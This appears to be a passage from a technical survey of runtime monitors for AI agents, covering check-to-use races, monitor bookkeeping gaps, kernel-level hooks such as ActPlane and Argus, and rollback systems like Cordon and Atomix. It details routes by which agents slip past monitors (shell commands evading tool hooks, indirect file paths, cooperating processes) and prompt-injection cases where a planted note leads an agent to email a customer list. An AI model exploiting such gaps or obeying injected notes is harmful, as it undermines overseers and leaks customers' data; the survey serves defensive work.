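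Wang's second design, *[RFC PATCH v2 0/3] seccomp*, let the supervisor describe a substitute call, with its arguments in a kernel buffer, for the kernel to run instead of the original. This reduced the kernel change from about 1,000 lines in five parts of the kernel to about 540 lines in one. By July the design had changed again, and Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v5 6/7] docs/seccomp*, set out its limits. The supervisor can replace only arguments that the kernel reads, not ones the kernel writes to, and cannot turn one type of call into another. Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v7 0/8] seccomp*, posted a seventh version on 24 July. Seven versions in under three months suggest that this guarantee is hard to add to a kernel that other developers also have to maintain.

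### The same gap around an agent's tool calls

Tool calls have the same gap, and it can be far longer. When a person has to approve a call, *t*₁ and *t*₂ may be a day apart. Suppose the agent asks to email `report.pdf` to a contractor. The reviewer opens the file, finds nothing wrong and approves the call. If the mail tool reads `report.pdf` from the disk when it sends the email, the contractor gets whatever the file contains then. That may include the customer list if the agent or a colleague has updated the report since the review.

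Both of the older remedies apply here. The agent software can copy the attachment when it asks for approval, show the reviewer the copy, and send that same copy. Better still, the mail tool can be the only program with the password to the mail server, as Ostia's helper is the only process that can open files. The tool then checks and sends the message itself, so the agent cannot alter it in between. If the tool instead returned the checked message to the agent for sending, the agent could again change it after the check.

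The agent can also do the checking. It may read a configuration file, decide that the settings are safe, and run a program that uses the file several steps later. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) presented the first study of such races in agents built on language models, with a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks. It tested three defences: rewriting the user's prompt, monitoring whether the state has changed since the check, and fusing tools so that the check and the use happen together. Combined, they reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. That gain is modest compared with Ostia, whose design rules out most of the races, but a developer cannot foresee every pair of check and use when the agent chooses its own steps.

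Web pages are harder to keep unchanged than files, because the company cannot lock another firm's website or copy it into its own kernel. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only two papers on check-to-use races in agents. The second examined ten open-source browser agents and found the race to be common, because a page can change between the agent's plan and its click. For example, a price might rise or a button might move.

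A monitor can sometimes leave the final check to the service that carries out the action. Many online services accept a condition along with a request, such as "change this record only if it is still version 12" or "buy at no more than this price". The service tests the condition and makes the change in one step, so outdated information doesn't lead the agent to take the wrong action. Where a service offers no such condition, the monitor can check again just before the agent acts, which shortens the time between check and action but doesn't eliminate it.

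## When the monitor's picture of the system is wrong or incomplete

In a check-to-use race, the monitor has correct information when it checks an action, but that information goes out of date before the action runs. A monitor can also have wrong information from the start. Its own records of what the operating system is doing may contain a mistake, or it may never receive some of the events it needs. Either way, it can hold a forbidden action, apply the right rule, and still let the action through.

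### Records that drift from the kernel's

A system call often leaves out facts that a monitor needs. When a program makes a call to use descriptor 7, the call contains only the number. The monitor has to find out whether 7 stands for a file or a network connection, and whether the program may write to it or only read. It can query the kernel, which holds these facts, or infer them from the program's earlier calls and keep them in its own table, called mirrored state. Garfinkel explains that mirrored state is appealing because it requires no change to the kernel and saves a query at each decision.

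Janus used a table like this to control how a web server used TCP and UDP, the two main protocols for carrying data over the internet. Its rule let the server attach a TCP socket to port 80, the usual port for web traffic. The rule also let the server create UDP sockets, for example to look up internet addresses, but not attach them to a port. Janus recorded each socket's protocol in the table when the server created it, and checked the table when the server asked to attach the socket. But Linux lets a program make an existing descriptor number refer to a different open socket, and Janus did not update its table when this happened. The table could then list a number as TCP when it referred to a UDP socket in the kernel. Janus would then let the server attach that UDP socket to port 80, which the rule forbade.

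Experienced Unix programmers wrote this code and several other people read it, but nobody noticed the error until a rewrite several years later. The team could have added the missing kind of change to the table, but Garfinkel considered it safer to get the protocol from the kernel each time, through an existing interface that the team had overlooked.

A monitor's picture of the system can also be wrong because the monitor imitates the kernel's procedures, as Janus did before it left the kernel to resolve file names. The file a name refers to depends on the process using it. Two processes with different root folders may reach different files through the same full path. On Linux, the folder `/proc/self` describes whichever process opens it, so a monitor that follows a program's path there finds information about itself instead of the program. A later version of the kernel can also change the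 procedure, which makes the monitor's imitation out of date.

Agent software can contain the same bookkeeping error. Suppose a company enforces the rule "no outside email after reading the customer list" with two hooks. One runs when the agent uses its file-reading tool and sets a flag if the file is the customer list. The other holds each outside email until it has checked the flag. If the agent reads the list with a shell command, nothing sets the flag, and the second hook allows the email. Testing the email hook alone would not reveal the fault, because that hook responds correctly to the flag. The company could instead set the flag from a kernel hook that runs whenever any of the agent's programs opens the list.

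### Routes that the monitor does not cover

A monitor can guard the calls that open, rename and delete files and still miss other ways to reach the same files. Garfinkel calls these indirect paths. A program barred from opening files can still create one by crashing, because the system may save its memory to disk. One process can pass an open file to another, which then never has to open it. A program can also get information from a service running on the machine with wider permissions, such as one that looks up user accounts.

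Two processes can also combine their permissions. If a process that can read sensitive data but not use the network is able to exchange messages or share a folder with one that has only network access, the data can leave the machine even though each process obeys its own rule. A company creates this arrangement if it gives one agent the customer list and another the mail tool. Garfinkel notes that the extreme case is the confinement problem, which Butler Lampson described in 1973, of how to keep a program from passing on information by any means. For practical systems, Garfinkel recommends identifying every direct or indirect route to each resource and writing down the design's assumptions, since a later version of the operating system may break them.

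#### K23 and the calls that other tools miss

The interception mechanism itself can have gaps. *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis et al., 2025) examined two recent tools, zpoline and lazypoline. Both work inside the monitored program's memory, where they replace the machine instructions that make system calls with instructions that jump to the monitor's code. This is much faster than waking a separate process for every call, as Janus did. The tools' designers claimed that both intercept every system call, but *Clair Obscur* found that neither does.

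Both tools miss whatever happens before their code is in memory. Even `ls`, which just lists the files in a folder, makes more than 100 system calls before that point. Linux also handles some requests, such as for the time of day, from an area of the program's own memory, so there is no system call instruction to replace. zpoline searches for system call instructions only once, at the start, so it misses those in code that the program loads or generates later.

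Both tools also depend on a setting that a program normally passes on to any program it starts. Ordinary software sometimes doesn't pass it on, and the new program then runs unmonitored. The researchers discovered this when one of their own tests accidentally switched off the monitoring. The tools can also corrupt a program by overwriting data in memory that happens to look like a system call instruction.

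Gómez Moreno and colleagues built a replacement, K23, from three mechanisms that are each either too slow or incomplete when used alone. K23 needs some preparation. The developer first runs the program on typical inputs in a controlled setting, and K23 logs which instructions make system calls. There are surprisingly few of these, from 7 in a program that prints the name of the current folder to 92 in the Redis database. When the program runs for real, K23 proceeds in three steps:

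1. A separate process follows the program from its first instruction through Linux's debugging interface. This is slow, but starting up takes little time. The process also turns off the shortcut for requests such as the time of day, so that they become ordinary system calls.
2. Once K23's own code is in memory, it takes over and rewrites the logged instructions. It rewrites no others, so it cannot mistake data for code.
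3. If any other instruction makes a system call, a Linux feature called Syscall User Dispatch interrupts the program and passes the call to the same monitoring code.

If the program starts another program, the separate process attaches itself again and the steps repeat.

In a stress test of 100 million trivial system calls, K23 took 1.28 to 1.39 times as long as an unmonitored run, depending on which extra safety checks were on. Syscall User Dispatch took 15.3 times as long when it handled every call. Enabling it without using it took 1.23 times as long, so most of K23's slowdown comes from keeping it on as a fallback for calls that the preparation missed. On web servers and databases, K23 ran at about 98% of normal speed, compared with 57% for Syscall User Dispatch alone.

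K23 suits known programs better than agents. An agent constantly writes and runs new programs, for which no log exists, so their calls would go through K23's slower fallback. K23 also shares memory with the program it monitors and relies on some other mechanism to protect its records there. A monitor in the kernel does not need that protection, because ordinary programs cannot write to the kernel's memory.

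### What a tool call leaves out and what a system call leaves out

As in the earlier example of the planted backdoor, a hook on tool calls misses much of what a script does once it starts, and a kernel hook, even one that receives every system call, gives no indication of why the agent wanted the script's operations. Zheng and colleagues call this the semantic gap in their work on AgentSight.

AgentSight and three newer systems use eBPF to narrow the gap. AgentSight and Agent-Warden only record actions, while ActPlane and Argus can also block them.

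#### AgentSight

AgentSight captures model traffic through hooks on the encryption library, where the messages are readable, and matches it with kernel events. The developer does not have to change the agent. In the kernel, AgentSight follows every process the agent starts and discards events from the rest of the machine.

AgentSight can also uncover faults unrelated to attacks. In one test, an agent kept repeating the same failing web search, and the second model, which reads the matched events, identified the cause. In another, AgentSight recorded six coding agents that delayed one another by repeatedly locking files the others needed. Monitoring made three programming tasks take 0.4% to 4.9% longer, or 2.9% on average, though Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times.

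The links between replies and events are educated guesses. If a file opens just after the model's reply mentions its name, the reply probably caused the file to open, but another program may have opened it by coincidence. An investigator who reads the record later can allow for this uncertainty, but a guessed link would be a weaker basis for refusing an action.

#### Agent-Warden

Following the agent's processes does not help when its influence passes through a file. Suppose the agent saves a copy of the customer list in a shared folder, and a backup job that the agent did not start later copies it to another machine. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, track such cases by marking processes and files. The agent's process has a mark from the start, and the mark spreads by four rules:

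- A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
- A marked process marks any file it writes to.
- A marked file marks any process that reads it.
- When a marked process ends, the process that started it becomes marked too.

The mark belongs to the kernel's record of the file and not to the file's name, so it survives renaming.

In the main test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated script on the same machine then read it. Langfuse, a tool that records what agent software reports about itself, had a trace that ended at the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two types of processor and two ways of storing the marks. It increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5%.

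The two ways of storing marks raise the problem of mirrored state again. The first uses a table indexed by process number. Linux reuses these numbers, so Agent-Warden has to delete old entries itself, or an unrelated process could get the agent's mark. The second attaches each mark to the kernel's own record of the process or file, and the kernel discards both together. This was no faster in the tests, but it leaves less bookkeeping to get wrong. However, the kernel can drop its record of a file from memory while the file is still on disk, and the mark is then lost.

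Agent-Warden cannot prevent anything, because its hooks act only after an operation has succeeded, and a separate program assembles the chain of events later. Cui and colleagues leave enforcement to future work. Adding it would not be simple, because a mark means only that the agent may have influenced something. For example, cutting off network access for every program that read a marked file would probably stop a lot of harmless work.

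### Adding purpose to a monitor that can block

#### ActPlane

A kernel rule has to be specific. Coding agents are often told to "run the tests before committing", which means testing their changes before saving them to the project's history. A kernel hook cannot apply this rule until somebody specifies which command runs the tests in that project. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, collected the instruction files that 64 software projects give their agents and found 1,361 rules in them. For 83% of these rules, the operating system could observe whether an agent obeyed, but about three quarters of those observable rules depended on facts about the project or the current task.

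ActPlane therefore has an AI model read the project and write the kernel rules in a small, purpose-built language. Each rule names an operation, the conditions that forbid it or trigger a reminder, an explanation for the agent, and one of three responses. "Block" refuses the operation through an LSM hook before it happens. "Kill" ends the process after the operation. "Notify" only sends the agent a message. When a model translated 607 of the projects' rules, 66% of the resulting clauses used "notify", 29% "block" and 5% "kill". The individual rule thus determines whether ActPlane controls the agent or only sends it messages.

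An agent that writes its own rules could write lax ones, particularly if it has read a malicious web page. ActPlane therefore lets the company load rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add to these but cannot weaken them. Zheng and colleagues claim only that the rules an agent adds later help an agent that is trying to comply.

The ActPlane evaluation used 190 recorded sequences of coding work, of which 114 broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations. Three systems that check tool calls detected 34% to 40%, and they missed almost all the violations where the forbidden effect came from inside a harmless-looking program.

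After a refusal, the agent went on to comply in 31% of the detected cases when ActPlane returned only the kernel's bare error, and in 98% when it gave an explanation such as "run the tests first". But with explanations, wrongful interventions also rose from 1 to 18 among the 76 sequences that broke no rule. Garfinkel found a related problem in ordinary programs, some of which ignore a refusal and continue in an unsafe state. For example, a server might try to give up its administrator rights and keep running with them when the request fails. Garfinkel recommended ending the program in such cases instead of refusing the call.

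A second test used 361 office and personal-assistant tasks. Before the agent began each task, a model wrote the rules from the task's description alone. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of the tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of these, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it. A company could accept that rate if ActPlane responded by sending the agent a message, but could hardly accept it if ActPlane ended the agent's work each time.

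The 28 failures show what a kernel hook can miss. In some, the harm lay in the content of a chat message or file, which ActPlane does not evaluate. In others, the agent uploaded a file or changed a database inside a separate service. ActPlane had a suitable rule for these cases but no hook where the change took place. Rules that name a program can also miss an action, because another program may do the same job. A rule about the effect, such as the network connection, covers both programs. ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a replayed agent session with 32 rules, and at most 8.4% to heavier work with 100 rules.

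#### Argus

Argus, presented in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026), judges each operation against what the user asked for. It is designed for cases in which an agent reads a document containing malicious instructions and follows them. Argus copies the user's request from the traffic between the agent and its model. It accepts the text only if the same words arrived through a channel that the user controls, such as the keyboard, so text from a web page cannot be mistaken for the user's request. A model then lists the files and internet addresses that the request names and what the agent may do with each.

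Argus lets most operations go ahead and judges some of them afterwards, but it holds operations that can do damage outside the task: sending data over the network, changing files outside the project folder, deleting or replacing files that existed before the session, and sending signals to unrelated processes. In the project folder example, it would hold both the deletion of the old file and the connection that carries the email. The request to tidy the folder does not name the file, so a second model would have to judge whether the task calls for deleting it.

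An eBPF program cannot wait several seconds for a model's answer, so Argus leaves the decision to a daemon, an ordinary program outside the kernel. The eBPF program on the LSM hook aborts the system call before it takes effect and pauses the process. The daemon then decides, consulting the second model if necessary. If the daemon approves, it wakes the process, the kernel restarts the call, and this time the hook finds the approval. If the daemon refuses, it kills the process that made the call and any processes started from it. The agent keeps running, learns that its command failed, and can try another way. After ten interventions, Argus ends the session.

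The daemon works out which file an event concerns from a table of each process's descriptors, the kind of table that led to errors in Janus. The hooks decide permissions from the kernel's own record of the file or network address, so an error in the table might make the log inaccurate but should not make a hook approve the wrong file. The daemon also resolves some file names itself, which Garfinkel advises against. The second pass through the hook offers some protection here, because the hook compares the approval with the file the kernel actually found.

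Argus fails closed. It treats a missing or late decision as a refusal, and the hook blocks any operation that needs approval if the buffer that carries events to the daemon is full.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with four models on 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones. They ran every scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. On average, 74.1% of the attacks failed, but this overstates Argus's effect because it includes attacks that the model itself ignored. The fairer measure is the drop in the attack success rate compared with the same model without Argus, which averaged 28.6 percentage points. For GPT-5.1, the rate fell from 97.3% to 38.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 already resisted most attacks without Argus, and its rate fell from 8.1% to zero.

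Argus did well when an attack required actions clearly unrelated to the task. It did much worse when the attack used the same file reads, searches and web requests as legitimate work. With three of the four models, only 20% to 47% of those attacks failed. The hooks could hold the crucial operations, but the second model often failed to identify them as serving the attacker. False alarms ranged from none with two of the models to 27.9% of harmless runs with GLM-5.2. They did little damage, because the agents usually found another way to do the task, and the share of completed tasks fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average.

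| System | What it draws on | Can it block? | Main result | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Model traffic and kernel events | No | Its second model recognised an attack afterwards | 2.9% on average |
| Agent-Warden | Process and file events | No | Traced influence through a file in 120 of 120 runs | 0.2–3.5% |
| ActPlane | Kernel events and rules written by a model | Yes, with "block"; "kill" acts after the operation | Stopped 78 of 106 unsafe tasks and intervened in 16% of safe ones | 1.9–8.4% |
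| Argus | The user's request and kernel events | Yes, for operations that reach outside the task | Cut successful attacks by 28.6 points; 0–27.9% false alarms | 21 milliseconds to attach |

### Why kernel events alone are not enough

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) sets out requirements for products that secure agents' actions. Such a product must intercept each action before execution, keep a history of the session, compare the action with the company's rules and the user's intent, enforce the resulting decision, and keep a record that reveals any tampering. Systems that analyse logs fail the first requirement because they receive events after the actions have happened. AARM allows interception in four places: a gateway between the agent and its tools, the toolkit developers use to build the agent, the kernel, and hooks supplied by the agent's vendor.

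The session history has to include the user's original request, but system calls do not contain it. Errico points out that deleting database records looks dangerous but is right if the user asked the agent to "clean up my test data". The system calls for a requested deletion and an unrequested one can be identical. A kernel monitor therefore needs a second source of information to meet AARM's requirements. Argus, for example, uses the user's keyboard input and the model's traffic.

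Hooks in the agent software have that information, but Errico argues that software that processes untrusted text cannot be a reliable security boundary. A company can reduce both weaknesses by combining the two kinds of hook, so that one supplies the request and the other confirms what the command did. This works only for actions on the company's own machines. If the agent sends email through another firm's server, the recipient and attachment have to be checked before the request leaves or at the mail service.

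## Letting the check run late by holding back or undoing effects

A monitor can finish its check after an action and still prevent the harm if the action's effects aren't final until then. Suppose the agent works on a copy of the project folder, and the mail tool puts outgoing messages in a queue. The agent deletes the old file from the copy, writes the email with the customer list, and carries on working without waiting for the monitor. A few seconds later, the monitor rejects the email. The company's software removes the message from the queue and discards the copy. The original file is still there, and the list never left the company.

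Delaying an action's effects until the check finishes is the main exception to the rule that an asynchronous hook can only detect or record. The agent keeps running while something other than the hook holds the effects back. In theory, edit automata already work this way when they suppress an action and release it later. OpenAI's parallel guardrails also let the agent keep running, but they don't hold back effects, so if the agent cancels an order before a guardrail trips, the order stays cancelled.

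### The output commit problem

Engineers first studied provisional effects to deal with computer crashes. A long scientific computation on many machines shouldn't have to start over because one of them failed. In rollback recovery, each process regularly saves a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, to storage that survives a failure, and restarts from it after a crash. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes two difficulties that also affect monitors.

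The first comes from messages between processes. If process A sends a message to process B, then crashes and returns to a checkpoint from before the message, B has received a message that A's restored state has no record of sending. B has to roll back too, and so may any process that B has contacted since. In the worst case, one rollback forces another until the whole computation is back at its start. Processes can avoid this by coordinating their checkpoints.

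The second difficulty is that the system cannot roll back its effects on the outside world. A printer cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine cannot recover money it has handed to a customer. Before releasing any output, the system must therefore ensure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later, which is known as the output commit problem. A program can often continue while the system saves its state in the background, but its output has to wait until the system has saved enough to recover that state.

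The same problem arises with a monitor, but the condition for releasing the email is that every step that led to it has passed its check. Checking the email alone is not enough, because a harmless-looking summary may come from a file the agent should not have opened.

### Speck: checking a program while it runs ahead

Nightingale, Peek and colleagues (2008), in *Parallelizing Security Checks on Commodity Hardware*, applied this idea to security. Some of the best checks of the time were too slow to use. Taint analysis, for example, follows data from untrusted sources through a program's memory, and their version made a program run about 18 times slower. Running the check separately would have avoided the delay, but the attack might then have succeeded before the check found it. Their system, Speck, runs the check separately and keeps the program's effects provisional in the meantime:

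1. Speck divides the program's run into periods of 25 to 50 milliseconds and makes a copy of the program at the start of each one.
2. The original program continues without checks. The kernel keeps a log for undoing its changes and tracks what depends on them. If the program writes to a file, for instance, the file becomes provisional too.
3. The copies repeat the original's work on other processor cores, with the checks switched on. Speck feeds them the results that the original received from its system calls, so they follow the same path.
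4. Speck holds output to the screen and the network until the checks behind it have passed. If the program tries something that Speck can neither undo nor hold back, the program has to wait.
5. If the checks pass, Speck releases the output. If one fails, Speck ends the program and restores the files and other processes that depended on it.

Speck makes a provisional program wait at any system call that Speck was not built to handle. A gap in its coverage therefore usually delays the program instead of letting an effect escape.

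Nightingale and colleagues tested three checks. The table shows each check's speed under Speck relative to its speed when run the ordinary way, with the program waiting for it to finish.

| Check | 4 cores | 8 cores |
|---|---|---|
| Search memory for a piece of sensitive data whenever the program writes to it | 4 times as fast | 7.5 times |
| Scan files for viruses when the program closes them | 3.3 times | 2.8 times |
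| Taint analysis | 1.6 times | 2 times |

The memory search gained most because each search is independent. Taint analysis gained least because each check needs the results of all the earlier ones, so the last part of the work must run in order. The virus scanner did worse with eight cores than with four, and the researchers suspected that the cores were competing for memory access.

The four-core results are better evidence for the whole design than the eight-core results, which measured only the parallel checking. The part of Speck that makes effects provisional needed an old version of Linux that would not start on the eight-core machine. In earlier work, making effects provisional typically slowed programs by a few percent or less.

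Monitoring an AI agent would usually be easier than taint analysis, because the monitor could judge a tool call from the call itself and a record of earlier steps, without running the program again. Speck handled virus scanning in a similar way, sending the file's name to the next free scanner without copying the program.

### The time saved over 100 steps

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps of 3 seconds each, the monitor needs 2 seconds to check a step, and ten of the steps have an external effect. If the agent waits for every check, the task takes

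100 × (3 + 2) = 500 seconds.

If it runs ahead and waits only before an external effect, the task takes at most

100 × 3 + 10 × 2 = 320 seconds.

Before each external effect, the agent must wait for the check on that step and for any earlier checks that are still running. The earlier checks began sooner and take no longer, so all of them finish within the same 2 seconds. But if the mail tool can queue a message and the agent doesn't need a reply, the agent can continue while the message waits. If all ten effects can be queued this way, the task takes about 302 seconds, including the final check.

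Suppose an agent takes *N* steps of *s* seconds each, each step's check takes *c* seconds, and *k* of the steps have external effects. Running ahead of the checks reduces the total time from *N*(*s* + *c*) to at most *Ns* + *kc*. This saves at least (*N* − *k*)*c*, or 180 seconds in this example. If every step has an external effect that the agent must wait for, *k* equals *N* and running ahead saves no time.

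These figures assume that checks can run in parallel with the agent and, if they are slow, with each other. One checker can keep up with 2-second checks because a new step arrives every 3 seconds. With 5-second checks, one checker would need 500 seconds for the checks alone. Several checkers in parallel would lower the limit to 350 seconds, compared with 800 if the agent waited for each check.

### The work lost when a check fails

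Suppose the software saves a snapshot before each step, and the monitor rejects step 40 when the agent is already 2 seconds into step 41. Restoring the snapshot from before step 40 discards 3 seconds of work on that step and 2 seconds on the next. An agent that waited for the check would have lost the same 5 seconds, 3 on the step and 2 waiting, so running ahead wastes some computing but almost no extra time.

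The loss grows if snapshots are rare or checks are slow. If the software took a snapshot only after every ten steps, it would have to return to the end of step 30 and discard more than 30 seconds of work. If a person needed five minutes to review each step, the agent could finish all 100 steps before the first decision, and rejecting step 1 would mean discarding everything. But waiting for 100 such reviews would take more than eight hours, so letting the agent run ahead may still be worthwhile if rejections are rare.

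Undoing an agent's work may discard good changes along with bad ones. *EvoUndo* (2026), a system for agents that modify their own software, includes a test in which the software must undo one change and keep a later, valid one. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 tasks because it erased the later change too. A company whose rollback would erase good work has to let the agent redo that work or keep a more detailed record of which changes depend on which.

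*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) speeds up tasks that consist of several model calls by starting the next call while a verifier, often another model, checks the last one for mistakes. This reduced running time by up to 48.7% compared with waiting for the verifier. It works because most verifiers commonly left more than 60% of the original answers unchanged in instruction, coding and maths tasks.

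When a verifier corrects an answer, Sherlock rolls back only if the new version differs enough from the old one. That is sensible for catching mistakes but would be dangerous in a security monitor, because two emails that differ only in the recipient's address are almost identical.

### Snapshots, transactions and undo for agents

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal to check an AI model's actions after they run. Patil and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will carry it out. GoEX offers an undo where it can. For example, it could copy an email before deleting it. For actions that nobody can undo, they propose "damage confinement", which means limiting the agent's permissions until the worst outcome is tolerable. A user might let the agent read email but not send it.

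Rollback is still rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' memory and state, found some form of it in only 27 of 435 works, and methods for undoing external effects were even rarer. But several systems from 2026 offer rollback.

#### Restoring the agent's own machine

Taking a snapshot before every step is practical only if snapshots are fast. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, found that a coding agent's average step changed about 0.005% of the data in its file system and 12.2% of its process memory. Their sandbox saves only these changes. A snapshot takes 10.83 milliseconds of work, which DeltaBox does while the agent waits for its model, and a rollback takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. Two existing sandboxes needed roughly a second for a snapshot and about half a second for a rollback. Even without this overlap, DeltaBox's snapshots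 would add only about one second to the 100-step task.

DeltaBox restores files and running programs together. If it restored only the files, a program might keep using contents no longer on the disk. Dong and colleagues built it to let agents try many solutions to a problem, but a monitor that rejects a step could use the same rollback.

#### Reversing changes on a remote service

A snapshot of the agent's machine doesn't include a database on another machine. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore routes the agent's requests through a proxy. Before the agent changes a database, the proxy saves the old values of the affected rows. It also records a compensating action, an operation that reverses the change. To roll back, Planarian applies the compensating actions in reverse order and then restores the agent's machine.

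If the proxy cannot compensate for a request, it refuses the request before it runs. Planarian can therefore check some actions late only because it blocks others. It added 1% to 3% to the time for system and database administration tasks. The prototype's proxy supports only database requests, and any other service would need its own rules for reversing changes.

Planarian leaves the agent's conversation history in place after a rollback and adds an explanation of what happened, so that the agent can learn from the failed attempt. This could cause trouble for a monitor. If a note in the folder led the agent to try to email the customer list, the note's text would still be in the agent's history. The company would have to remove it or expect the agent to try again.

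#### Holding everything until the end of a task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes takes effect together or not at all. Cordon applies an agent's file changes to a separate copy and holds its external actions in an outbox. It also tracks which results the agent used to produce each change or message. When the task is ready to take effect, Cordon checks all of this together, then releases the effects or discards them.

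In an example from the Cordon paper, an agent investigates a system failure. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message for the team. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the message might reveal the key. A late check has an advantage here because Cordon can trace the message back to the logs.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 tasks with a harmful effect. Without protection, the effect went ahead in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped it in 14 tasks, detected it too late in 5 and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it in all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so a company should not expect a perfect score on its own tasks. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

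Cordon's median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent's work could continue correctly afterwards in all 15 trials. Restoring the files with Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences, and the work could not continue correctly in any trial. Git restores only the files it tracks, and the failed steps had also created files it did not track.

#### Treating each kind of effect differently

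Holding back every effect would be awkward for an agent that books a holiday, because it needs to know whether the hotel has a room before it books the flight. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts effects into three main classes. It carries out reversible effects, such as a hotel booking, immediately and compensates for them later if necessary. It delays effects that it can apply later, such as some file changes. It also holds irreversible effects, such as a confirmation email, and tells the agent that they are queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and discards the email.

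The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should not have been sent, for reasons such as a failed tool, a timeout or a veto just before release.

| Arrangement | Emails that went out anyway |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions after a failure | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

Every arrangement still delivered all 500 emails in a matching set that should have gone out. Two older techniques also let no bad emails through, because the researchers had set them up to hold emails back. The last row matters most to a company planning to use such a system, because a developer has to tell Atomix which effects are irreversible, and one wrong label removed most of the protection.

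#### Rules for running ahead

Developers who let agents run ahead purely for speed have arrived at similar rules. Their software guesses the agent's next tool call and starts it early. *Speculative Actions* (2025) limits this to cases where the software can reverse a wrong guess or repair it, for example with a refund. In *SPECMEM* (2026), each tool has a label showing whether it is safe to run early. The software may prepare an unsafe call in advance but executes it only after verifying the guess. The paper concludes that high confidence in a guess is not enough to justify running an unsafe call early.

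*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) also permits an early action, such as setting a value in a record, if a corrected second run would overwrite it. This works when the guess was merely wrong, but if a monitor rejects the action altogether, no corrected run follows and the bad value stays in the record. A company using the paper's rules for oversight would need to leave this one out.

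### Effects that a rollback cannot reach

Other programs may use a provisional change before the monitor rejects it. Suppose the agent wrongly marks an order as paid in a shared database, and the shipping program sends the goods two seconds later. Restoring the old value doesn't bring the goods back. Speck can roll back another process on the same machine, but not a physical delivery. Planarian guarantees consistency only if no other user affects the agent's part of the service. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see Atomix's reversible effects before it cancels them. Holding changes back avoids this problem, but other users then see even correct changes late.

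A compensating action also differs from a true undo. Cancelling the hotel booking may cost a fee, and another guest may have booked elsewhere because the room was taken. If the cancellation fails, Atomix reports the problem to a person. Releasing effects that the software has held back can also fail partway. If a task ends with two emails to different companies, the first may go out and the second may fail. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that only the receiving services could prevent this, by agreeing to accept both or neither.

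Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* that restoring a checkpoint cannot undo an earlier authorisation or a request already sent. Suppose a person approves one payment, the agent makes it, and the software then restores the agent to a checkpoint taken just after the approval. The agent could pay again with the same approval. To prevent this, the company has to keep the record of used approvals outside the checkpoint, where a rollback cannot erase it.

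Rollback cannot undo the disclosure of a secret, so a step that could disclose one should count as an external effect. Even fetching a web page can do this, because the request sends text to the website, and an agent could include a customer's name in a search. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* treats fetching a page as safe to run early because it changes nothing on the website, but a company that wants to protect its customer list would have to hold every web request until the checks have passed. If 60 of the 100 steps contacted the web, the limit in the earlier example would rise from 320 seconds to 420.

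The agent's requests to its model raise the same issue if another firm runs the model. Each request may contain whatever the agent has just read, and the agent cannot choose its next step without the reply. The company must either trust that firm with the data or make the agent wait for the check at every step, which brings the time back to 500 seconds.

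## What a monitor that acts too late to prevent can still do

An email that has left the company can't be rolled back, but a monitor that detects it a minute later is still useful. In the project folder example, the company could halt the agent before it sends the customer list to a second address, and revoke its access to the mail tool. The record would show which customers to warn. It would also show that the agent had followed a note in the folder, so somebody could delete the note before another agent reads it. The company can do more of this if the monitor acts sooner and its record is more complete.

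### How much an agent does during the delay

The delay has three parts. Delivery is the time a report takes to reach the monitor. Judgement is the time until the monitor decides that something is wrong, including any time the report spends in a queue. Response is the time from that decision until the agent can no longer act. The agent keeps working throughout, so if it makes *r* calls a minute and the three parts add up to *d* minutes, it completes about

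*r* × *d* calls

after the one that should have raised the alarm. At 12 calls a minute and a delay of 30 minutes, that is 360 calls.

Suppose the 30 minutes consist of a short wait for the report, a few minutes of analysis by a second model, and a long wait for the person on call to read the alert and halt the agent.

| Part of the delay | Minutes | Calls the agent completes |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 1 | 12 |
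| Judgement | 4 | 48 |
| Response | 25 | 300 |

Letting the monitor halt the agent automatically could save nearly 300 calls, while a second model that worked twice as fast would save only 24. Some automatic halts will be mistaken, but if the agent can resume where it stopped, a mistaken halt wastes little more than the time until somebody restarts the agent.

The 360 calls are an upper limit on the further damage, since most of them may be harmless. That figure also assumes the agent has 30 minutes of work left. If the task ends after ten minutes, the agent makes 120 more calls, and the monitor's verdict comes too late to stop any of them.

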